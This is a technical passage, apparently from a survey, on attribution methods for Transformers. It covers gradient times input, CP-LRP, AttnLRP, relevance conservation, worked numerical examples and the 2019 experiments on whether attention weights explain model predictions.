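Here qⱼ denotes the matching scores between position j and all tokens, and Covⱼ is the covariance of those scores with the token vectors, with each token weighted by its attention weight. The head conserves relevance only if the last term is zero.

The proposition assumes centering, meaning that the matching scores and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights. Taken literally, this would make the head's output always zero, because the output is the weighted average of the token vectors. But the result doesn't need this assumption. The general equation in the paper's appendix has two extra terms, Eⱼ[(qⱼ − Eⱼ[qⱼ])x] and Eⱼ[qⱼ(x − Eⱼ[x])], where Eⱼ is the weighted average, and each equals the covariance with or without centering.

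Scaling the embeddings shows what the covariance term means. If they all grow, the matching scores grow too, and the softmax shifts attention towards the tokens that already match best. If those tokens raise the output more than the others do, the shift raises it further and the relevance adds up to too much, or to too little if they lower it.

The factor of 2 arises because the embeddings enter the matching score twice, once through the query and once through the key. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this double counting with single numbers. An input of 3, with a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, gives a query of 12, a key of 15 and a product of 180. The gradient-times-input score is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, although setting the input to zero would reduce the product by only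 180.

The total can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0, and the matching score is the token's number times the query. If the query is −1, the attention weights are 0.269 and 0.731, and the output is 0.269. Gradient times input gives the first token a score of 0.072, the second 0 and the query −0.197. These scores add up to −0.124, although the output is positive. If the query is +1, the output is 0.731 and the scores add up to 1.124.

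A head can conserve relevance and still give misleading scores. In another example from Edin and colleagues, a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0. The covariance is zero because both attended tokens have the same value. Lowering one token's matching score only moves weight to the other token, which has the same value, so the gradient for each matching score is zero. Gradient times input therefore gives the keys and query no credit for selecting these two tokens, although lowering both matching scores together would change the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

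### Layer normalization

Written out, with E for the mean, Var for the variance and a small constant ε that prevents division by zero, layer normalization is

yᵢ = (xᵢ − E[x]) / √(ε + Var[x])

According to Proposition 3.2,

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

The factor in brackets equals ε / (ε + Var[x]). If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total relevance gets through. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

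The gradient-times-input scores sum to zero because normalization removes scale. Doubling all the numbers doubles both their distances from the mean and their standard deviation, so the result stays the same (apart from the tiny effect of ε). The scores add up to the rate at which the output changes as the input is scaled, which is therefore zero. The same is true of any function whose output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, however large that output is.

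For x = (3, 1, −1), the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.633. Ignoring ε, the first normalized value is f = (3 − 1)/1.633 = 1.225.

| Number | Gradient of f | Score | Actual fall in f if set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.306 | 1.225 |
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.204 | −0.148 |
| −1 | 0.102 | −0.102 | −0.112 |
| Sum | | 0 | |

The first gradient is small because raising the 3 also raises the mean and the standard deviation, which undoes most of the gain.

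*Observable Propagation* (2023) shows the same fact geometrically. Its formula for the gradient of layer normalization contains a projection that removes the direction of the centered input, so the gradient is perpendicular to that input and their dot product is zero.

Ali and colleagues define the mean and variance over the tokens of a sequence, but a standard Transformer normalizes each token's vector separately. The algebra is the same, but the zero sum now applies to each token individually, which is worse for token scores. BERT, for example, normalizes the embeddings before its first layer, so computing gradient times input on the unnormalized embeddings gives every token a score of almost exactly zero. The scores are only useful if computed on the normalized embeddings.

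### What residual connections change

Residual connections are the reason that the scores don't simply vanish deeper in the network. They add two vectors, and addition conserves relevance, since both parts get the same gradient and each is multiplied by its own value. (The parts can still have extreme scores. Chefer and colleagues ran into numerical instability here, which is easy to picture if two parts such as 100 and −99 nearly cancel.)

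Suppose the vector (3, 1, −1) in the example is such a sum, with (1, 1, −1) coming along the residual connection and (2, 0, 0) from the layer. With the gradients in the table, the residual part scores −0.204 and the layer's part scores +0.204, so the two scores cancel. Edin and colleagues call this a zero-sum dynamic between components, because a larger contribution from one raises the divisor and so shrinks the contributions of all the others.

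Token scores can thus be far from zero while their total has little to do with the output. What the total measures depends on where the model normalizes. GPT-2 and Llama normalize a copy of the vector at the start of each layer's computation, and normalize once more before the readout. The last normalization makes the relevance of the final vector sum to zero. The path through each layer's computation also begins with a normalization, so the relevance passed back along it sums to zero, and the relevance of whatever that layer added disappears from the total. The token scores therefore add up to minus the relevance of everything the layers added, so the total becomes more negative the more those additions support the answer.

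BERT instead normalizes after each addition. Scaling up its normalized embeddings changes the first layer's attention weights, but the next normalization cancels the rest of the change. If we ignore bias terms, the scores therefore add up to the effect of making that one layer's attention more peaked, which doesn't obviously explain the model's output.

### The totals on trained models

Ali and colleagues checked the totals on two small trained models. One classified the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset with 81.3% test accuracy. The other was a two-layer Graphormer, a Transformer for graphs, which recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 97.2% accuracy. Its inputs were patches of each image, linked to their neighbours. For each example, Ali and colleagues plotted the model's output against the sum of the gradient-times-input scores.

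A conserving method would put every point on the diagonal. On the film reviews, the sums did not track the output, and on MNIST, higher outputs tended to go with lower sums. Ali and colleagues found this negative relation surprising, but one would expect it in a network that normalizes before each layer, if the layers' additions support the answer. After Ali and colleagues corrected how relevance passes through the two components, the sums followed the output much more closely.

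Rollout, flow and gradient-weighted attention did not conserve the output on the film reviews either. This counts less against them because their scores were not meant to be shares of a logit.

### Wrong totals and wrong rankings

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that conservation gives meaning to a score's size and sign. Without it, a score of 0.8 for "deeply" does not mean that the word contributed 0.8 to the logit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, therefore regard gradient times input as explaining the logit's derivatives rather than the logit itself.

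But many users only want to know which tokens mattered most, and the ranking can be right even when the total is wrong. Halving every score, or adding the same constant to each, breaks conservation but leaves the order unchanged. In the normalization example, the scores add up to zero, yet they rank the three numbers in the same order as the actual effects of removal, and all three signs are right. The sizes are wrong, with the largest effect four times its score.

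The MNIST results suggest that this can happen in trained networks too. Ali and colleagues added image patches in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the correct digit. Gradient times input reached 0.942, compared with 0.948 for the corrected method and 0.324 for a random order. It ranked the patches almost as well as the corrected method, even though its totals had run nearly opposite to the output on the same task.

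Conservation does not guarantee a good explanation either. A method that gave the whole logit to the first token of every text would conserve it perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods, such as integrated gradients, that conserve the difference from a baseline output and treat inputs separately whenever the model does. It proves that, for reasonably flexible models, using these scores to infer how the output responds to changes near the current input is not guaranteed to beat random guessing. For very small changes, the plain gradient is more reliable. The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible models, so conserving methods may still do well on the models people actually train.

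The breaks harm a ranking when they distort some tokens more than others, which there is good reason to expect in a Transformer. Ali and colleagues point out that the covariance term differs from head to head, so some heads count for too much and others for too little. Tokens that influence the output through different heads then get different errors.

Tests on the internal activations of language models suggest that the errors can be severe. *Attribution Patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, introduced a similar first-order estimate for these activations. It predicts the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt, whereas gradient times input predicts the effect of setting it to zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared such estimates with the real effects on 100 prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model must name the recipient.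 For the outputs of the feed-forward networks in GPT-2 Large, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.006). When they replaced the gradients with LRP rules designed to conserve relevance, the correlation rose to 0.956. Those rules also change how relevance passes through the activation functions, so attention heads and normalization may not account for the whole improvement. These scores were for parts of the network rather than tokens, but token scores have also done poorly in language models. Arras and colleagues found near-chance results in tests of grammar on GPT-2 and Llama 3.

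Some errors would remain even if every component conserved relevance. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small Transformers to reverse or sort sequences and compared gradient-based rankings of their components with the damage from removing each one. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in some training runs it was negative. The gradient-based rankings placed components in early layers too high. Removing these components together did 14 times as much damage as their separate removals predicted, which means they had been compensating for one another. A first-order score measures the effect of one small change at a time, so it cannot detect this redundancy.

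## Corrected versions of gradient times input

Gradient times input goes wrong in a Transformer mainly because attention weights and normalization factors change along with the input. Ali and colleagues therefore proposed treating both as constants while computing the scores. Later papers call their method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. AttnLRP, a 2024 alternative, holds only the normalization factors constant and sends some relevance through the attention weights.

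### CP-LRP and the detach trick

With its attention weights fixed, a head's output yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ is a linear function of the token vectors, so the usual LRP rule for linear layers applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) R(yⱼ)

Each token receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output, calculated separately for each coordinate of the vectors. The token that supplies the query receives no relevance for doing so, because the query has no effect once the attention weights are fixed.

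In layer normalization, Ali and colleagues fix the divisor, √(ε + Var[x]), but not the mean. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so the same rule gives

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N)) R(yⱼ)

where N is the number of values normalized together, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The divisor cancels out.

Nobody has to program these rules. PyTorch, a software library widely used for such models, has a function called detach() that returns a number unchanged but makes the library treat it as a constant when computing gradients. Ali and colleagues rewrite two lines of the model:

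yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ · detach(pᵢⱼ)

yᵢ = (xᵢ − E[x]) / detach(√(ε + Var[x]))

The rewritten model makes the same predictions as the original, and applying ordinary gradient times input to it gives the CP-LRP scores. This is usually slightly faster than applying gradient times input to the original model, since there are fewer gradients to compute.

In the earlier normalization example, the input was (3, 1, −1) and f was the first normalized value, 1.225. With the divisor fixed at 1.633, the gradient of f is (1 − 1/3)/1.633 = 0.408 for the first number and −(1/3)/1.633 = −0.204 for each of the others.

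| Number | Plain gradient times input | CP-LRP | Actual fall in f if set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.306 | 1.225 | 1.225 |
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.204 | −0.148 |
| −1 | −0.102 | 0.204 | −0.112 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.225 | |

The CP-LRP scores add up to the output, and the score for the input 3 exactly matches the effect of removing it. But the score for −1 now has the wrong sign, because CP-LRP counts only the change in the mean. Setting −1 to zero raises the mean, which lowers f, but it also brings the three numbers closer together, which shrinks the divisor enough that f ends up higher than before.

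In a full model, bias terms and activation functions can still make the scores add up to something other than the logit. Arras and colleagues suggest checking the code by setting all bias terms to zero, since the scores should then sum exactly to the logit. GELU, the activation function in BERT and GPT-2, turns an input of 1 into 0.841, but its slope there is 1.083, so gradient times input passes back 29% too much relevance. Early versions of CP-LRP left this uncorrected. Later versions use an identity rule, which passes relevance through an activation function g unchanged. In code, the rule replaces g(z) with z · detach(g(z)/z).

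### AttnLRP

CP-LRP gives tokens no credit for directing the model's attention. Suppose that in "Slow but deeply moving", an early layer adds information about "but" to the marker's vector, and this makes a later head put most of its weight on "moving". CP-LRP credits "moving" with the head's output. It gives "but" no credit for this shift in attention, even if the head would otherwise have put its weight on "slow".

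In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object to this omission, which also prevents CP-LRP from explaining the queries and keys inside a model, because their relevance is always zero.

AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from Shapley values, setting absent factors to zero. For the toy model that multiplies two inputs of 1, the rule gives (½, ½), whereas plain gradient times input gives (1, 1).

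In an attention head, half the relevance goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. The second half must then pass back through the softmax to the matching scores. For a single position, with matching scores qᵢ and attention weights pᵢ, the rule is

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ))

Each matching score is itself a product of a query and a key, so its relevance splits equally between them.

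The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over N tokens gives each one a weight of 1/N even when every matching score is zero. They treat this default weight as a hidden bias term that absorbs relevance.

Some earlier forms of LRP assigned all the relevance back to the matching scores, including scores of zero. A later step divides by those scores, which can make the results extremely large. Achtibat and colleagues show this by asking LLaMA 2-7B how high a 1922 expedition climbed, according to a passage about Mount Everest. Token scores stayed between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP but reached about ±10¹⁵ under two older softmax rules. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct token in the passage. CP-LRP gave much of its score to the start-of-sequence marker and irrelevant words, though one passage is weak evidence against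 it.

The methods divide the credit differently in the two-token head from the previous section. Its tokens have the values 1 and 0 and its query is −1, so the attention weights are 0.269 and 0.731 and the output is 0.269. AttnLRP gives half the output, 0.134, to the first token's value and the other half to its attention weight. The softmax rule turns the attention weight's half into −1 × (0.134 − 0.269 × 0.134) = −0.098, which is split equally between the first token's key and the query, at −0.049 each.

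| | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient times input | 0.072 | 0 | −0.197 | −0.124 |
| CP-LRP | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| AttnLRP | 0.085 | 0 | −0.049 | 0.036 |
| Actual fall in output if set to 0 | 0.269 | 0 | −0.231 | |

CP-LRP scores the first token exactly right but misses the effect of the query, which lowers the output by reducing attention to that token. Plain gradient times input is nearly right for the query but scores the first token far too low. AttnLRP gets every sign right, but its scores are much too small and sum to only 0.036, compared with an output of 0.269.

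### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

The original AttnLRP software replaced PyTorch's own backward calculation with explicit relevance rules. In 2025, Arras and colleagues proved that the detach trick works for AttnLRP too. They rewrite the product of a and b as

z = ½ab + detach(½ab)

The modified product still equals ab, but the gradient passes through only one of its halves, so the gradient with respect to a is ½b · ∂f/∂z. Multiplying by a gives ½ab · ∂f/∂z, which is half the relevance of z, as the equal split requires. The softmax needs no change, because gradient times input already gives the rule that Achtibat and colleagues derived for it.

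AttnLRP is therefore ordinary gradient times input with a fixed normalization divisor, the identity rule for activation functions and a halved gradient at every product. The query's score in the table is exactly a quarter of its plain gradient-times-input score because the query affects the output through two products, one with the key and one with the value.

Arras and colleagues timed their version on 1,000 sentences with two types of graphics processor. The median speed-up over the original software was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B. Their version also has no fractions, so it doesn't need the small constant that keeps the denominators in the explicit rules away from zero. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this gradient form to explain Transformers trained for forecasting and averages the absolute scores over many samples to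 estimate how much each input matters.

The proof also shows that AttnLRP shares a weakness with gradient times input. Its softmax step is plain gradient times input, so it gives the matching scores no credit in the cases of attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues described.

### Scores that depend on bracketing

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a different problem, which comes from the equal split. The attributions depend on how the multiplications are grouped. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute this as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). With the first bracketing, AttnLRP gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which passes 6 to each of its factors. With the second, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

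| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Plain gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any input to zero removes the whole output, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24. Plain gradient times input gives the same scores. They sum to 72 rather than 24, but they don't depend on how the multiplications are grouped, because a function's gradient is the same however a network computes it. AttnLRP's rule for N factors would give each input 8 if the network multiplied all three numbers in one step, but matrix multiplications combine only two factors at a time.

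An explanation method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same explanations for any two networks that compute the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* showed that LRP can violate this condition when two such networks arrange their ReLU functions differently.

To test the effect in a trained network, You and colleagues used linear attention, which has no softmax. Its output can be computed as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. They built both versions with the same weights, which recognized handwritten digits in 14 × 14 pixel images with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither version gave useful estimates of removal effects. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation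 of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone does not guarantee a good explanation.

The bracketing problem matters less in practice than the toy example suggests. In a standard Transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so nobody can rebracket them. Two people who explain the same Llama model with AttnLRP will normally get the same scores. But the example shows that the equal split is partly a convention. A value vector gets half the relevance because of where it enters the formula, regardless of its influence. CP-LRP also relies on a convention, because it always assigns all the relevance to the value vectors.

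### A comparison with leave-one-out

You and colleagues then asked which method better predicts the effect of removing a token from a real Transformer. They fine-tuned BERT-base to classify sentiment in SST, which consists of short extracts from film reviews, and in IMDB, which has full-length ones. For each text, they hid one token at a time using the attention mask, a setting that stops the model attending to chosen positions, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They computed the correlation between these changes and each method's scores within every text, then averaged over the texts:

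| Correlation with leave-one-out | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

CP-LRP did far better than AttnLRP on the short texts, but the two nearly tied on the long ones. You et al. suggest that longer reviews contain more tokens with related content. That would make leave-one-out a poor guide to a token's importance, because hiding one word of praise changes little when the review has ten others.

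To locate AttnLRP's errors, they switched its attention step to CP-LRP's treatment in each of BERT's 12 layers separately, in the first k layers, and in the last k. The largest gains came from middle and later layers. On SST, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10, and the correlation rose steeply once the first k layers included layer 6. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's treatment was sometimes better. A mixture of the two might therefore beat both, although the best place to switch could differ between models.

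You et al. blame the softmax rule. They argue that when all matching scores are equal, the softmax still produces attention weights, and LRP then spreads relevance over tokens that had no real effect. This seems doubtful for matching scores close to zero, because AttnLRP multiplies by the matching score and so passes almost nothing back through it.

Their other reason, that the rule replaces a curve with a straight line, is more convincing. If two tokens each have a matching score of 10, each has an attention weight of 0.5, and the slope of the softmax is 0.25. The straight line predicts that setting one score to zero would lower that token's weight by 2.5, five times the weight itself. If the scores are 10 and 0, the slope is almost zero, so the line predicts almost no change from setting the 10 to zero, although the weight would fall from nearly 1 to 0.5.

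The study covers only one standard Transformer, BERT-base. Its tests hide tokens, which gives the model inputs unlike those it saw in training. The study also leaves out plain gradient times input, so it doesn't show how much either correction improves on the original method.

Part of CP-LRP's lead might also come from how You et al. scaled the scores. They normalized each text's scores to sum to one. If they did so by dividing by the total, a negative total would have reversed the sign of every score in that text. That could have happened more often with AttnLRP and integrated gradients than with CP-LRP, whose total stays close to the logit.

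The result also does not show which method is better overall. In Arras and colleagues' grammar tests, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2.

### Relevance for word positions

Attention alone does not account for word order, so Transformers need information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods gave this information no relevance of its own.

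BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector Pᵢ to each token's embedding Eᵢ. The relevance of the sum zᵢ can be divided in proportion, coordinate by coordinate:

R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ R(zᵢ) / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ)

If an explanation keeps only the embedding's share, its scores no longer add up to the output. When Ali and colleagues checked the totals, they avoided this by treating the sum of the two vectors as the input.

In every layer, Llama models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, instead of using position vectors. Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. Their rule needs a method such as AttnLRP, because CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance from its embedding and from its positions in all the layers.

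They tested the scores by adding tokens back in order of importance and measuring how well the model's output recovered, with higher numbers being better:

| | AttnLRP | Position only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The combined scores did best each time, but the gains are small. More surprisingly, position alone did about as well as AttnLRP. This probably doesn't mean that word order matters as much as the words, because the relevance of a rotation comes from the query and key it rotates, which also carry the token's content. The label "position only" is therefore somewhat misleading.

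The improvement also depends on how the scores are added up. When Bakish and colleagues dropped the separate sums of positive values for each layer, their result on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discarding negative relevance rather than including positions.

### From tokens to parts of the model

Programmers must normally adapt LRP to each new kind of model by hand. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead works on the graph of operations that the software records to compute gradients. It moves backwards through this graph and passes relevance on from an operation once all the relevance due to that operation has arrived. If a step has to wait, the algorithm records the calculation in a placeholder, called a promise, and completes it later. This should make LRP easier to apply to unfamiliar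 models. Any rule that splits products equally would still have the bracketing problem, because the graph contains the multiplications in the order the programmer wrote them.

LRP also gives a score to every number inside the network, so researchers can use it to find the parts responsible for an answer. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where ice bears live, and it predicted "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they found a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched off this neuron and amplified another associated with sweets, the model's answer changed to a candy store. This is a single example, but the change confirms that the neurons influence the output.

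Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply the idea more systematically in RelP, their version of attribution patching, which replaces the gradients with LRP rules. Its advantage on GPT-2 Large mostly holds for other models and other parts of the network. The table shows how well both estimates correlate with the real effects on the same 100 prompts. The residual stream is the vector that the residual connections carry from layer to layer.

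| | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, gradients | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Small, RelP | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2-7B, gradients | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2-7B, RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the normalization rule, the identity rule for activation functions and, in models with multiplicative gates, the equal split for those gates. They left the attention heads uncorrected, so none of these improvements come from fixing the attention weights. Correcting the other components can therefore be enough to greatly improve estimates of the effects of a model's internal parts. Correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models they tested, which suggests that the estimates may get worse with size, although the models also differ in design.

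They also used RelP to look for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, they searched for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The components were features, patterns of activity that a separate network had learned to extract from the model. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, but RelP needed only one backward pass instead of ten gradient steps.

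## Experiments that alter the attention weights

In 2019, before the corrected gradient methods existed, researchers began to argue over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. To test this, they changed these weights in trained models and checked whether the predictions changed.

Most of those models were recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, reads the text in both directions, so any word's hidden state can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, and the classifier computes its answer from this average. Because each word has only one attention weight, the weights look much easier to interpret than BERT's 144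 attention matrices.

### Shuffled and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTMs on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

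They ranked the words of each text by attention, by leave-one-out and by a gradient score, then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well the rankings agreed. Their gradient score is in effect the absolute value of gradient times input, because they took the gradient with respect to an indicator that is 1 for the word present, and the chain rule turns this into the same dot product. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it, as CP-LRP later did.

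| Correlation of attention with | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative reviews | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, negative reviews | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Questions on CNN news articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, questions that need two facts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The last column comes from a simpler network in which each hidden state depends on only one word. Attention agreed with the gradients far better in this network, so Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's mixing of words causes the weaker agreement. They admit that unimportant words add noise to τ. But the same noise should have affected the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

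The next experiment shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and left the hidden states unchanged. The typical change in the prediction was often small, even when one word had originally held most of the weight.

They also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

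A two-class model in effect turns each hidden state into one number and averages those numbers using the attention weights. Suppose, for example, that the numbers for "Slow but deeply moving" are −1, 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give an average of 1.3. Weights of 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.3 give the same average, although "deeply" now has the largest weight instead of "moving".

In one clear exception, changing the attention weights changed the positive predictions of a model that recognized diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

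### Zeroed weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether its weights show which hidden states matter, regardless of which words those states describe. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the classifier. Their models classified questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. Some models had one attention layer, over words, and others had a second over sentences.

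In the recurrent models with a sentence layer, zeroing the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the model's decision. This may be partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

They then zeroed weights one after another until the decision flipped, using four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. The better the order, the fewer weights should need zeroing. Ordering by attention often beat the random order, but ordering by the gradient alone did better. They tested 16 models with recurrent or convolutional layers below the attention (a convolutional layer mixes each word only with its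 neighbours). In every model, the gradient order flipped the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Many decisions flipped only after a large share of the weights had been zeroed, so an explanation that listed those weights would be very long.

In models without those lower layers, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. That agrees with the last column of the table above: attention is a better guide when each vector describes a single word.

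These results favour gradients taken with respect to the attention weights. Ranking the weights by the product of attention weight and gradient is similar to gradient-weighted attention, but applied to one layer. Serrano and Smith did not test gradient times input.

### A trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the substituted weights. They argue that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a two-class model reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result, even though the model computed only one of them.

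They also object that attention weights come from parameters that were trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and never showed that any one model would produce them all.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. For each text, training minimizes

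TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's attention weights lie from the original's, and a larger λ puts more value on that distance.

Such adversaries exist. On four datasets, their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) stayed within 0.01 of the original model's, while their attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. On three of the four, pushing the weights further apart changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. On the short SST reviews, the weights could change almost arbitrarily without affecting the predictions.

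Two simpler checks help to interpret these numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with all attention weights held equal, and F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They dropped the news datasets because a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They also trained eight models from different random starting points. On diabetes summaries labelled negative, the weights varied widely between runs even without an adversary, which makes the large differences Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

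In their last test, they gave ready-made attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out useful words, the network should do well with them.

| F1 of the simple network, by source of weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
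| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best or nearly best everywhere, and on both sets of film reviews the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights. LSTM attention is clearly not arbitrary, but the test shows only that the weights mark informative words, not how the LSTM used them. The adversary may have moved the information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and then attended to it there. Its weights would be useless to a network that reads "was" alone, yet they could still correctly show where the adversary found its evidence. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, suspect this kind of redistribution.

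The adversarial model is similarly limited as evidence against attention because it is a different model from the original. Two models can reach the same answers in different ways, and their explanations should then differ.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that in these networks, different attention weights can usually produce the same prediction, and that the weights do not reliably show which input words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights can be found, and they urge caution in anyone seeking the "one true, faithful interpretation". But they also showed that the alternatives are harder to produce than they first appeared, and that trained weights contain information about the task.

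### Repeating the tests on other tasks and on Transformers

Much of the dispute turned out to depend on the task. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, altered the attention in recurrent networks for three kinds of task. The scores are accuracies, except for translation, where they are BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations:

| | Original score | Trained with equal weights | Equal weights imposed after training | Weights shuffled after training |
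|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Inference, SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions, bAbI (one fact) | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
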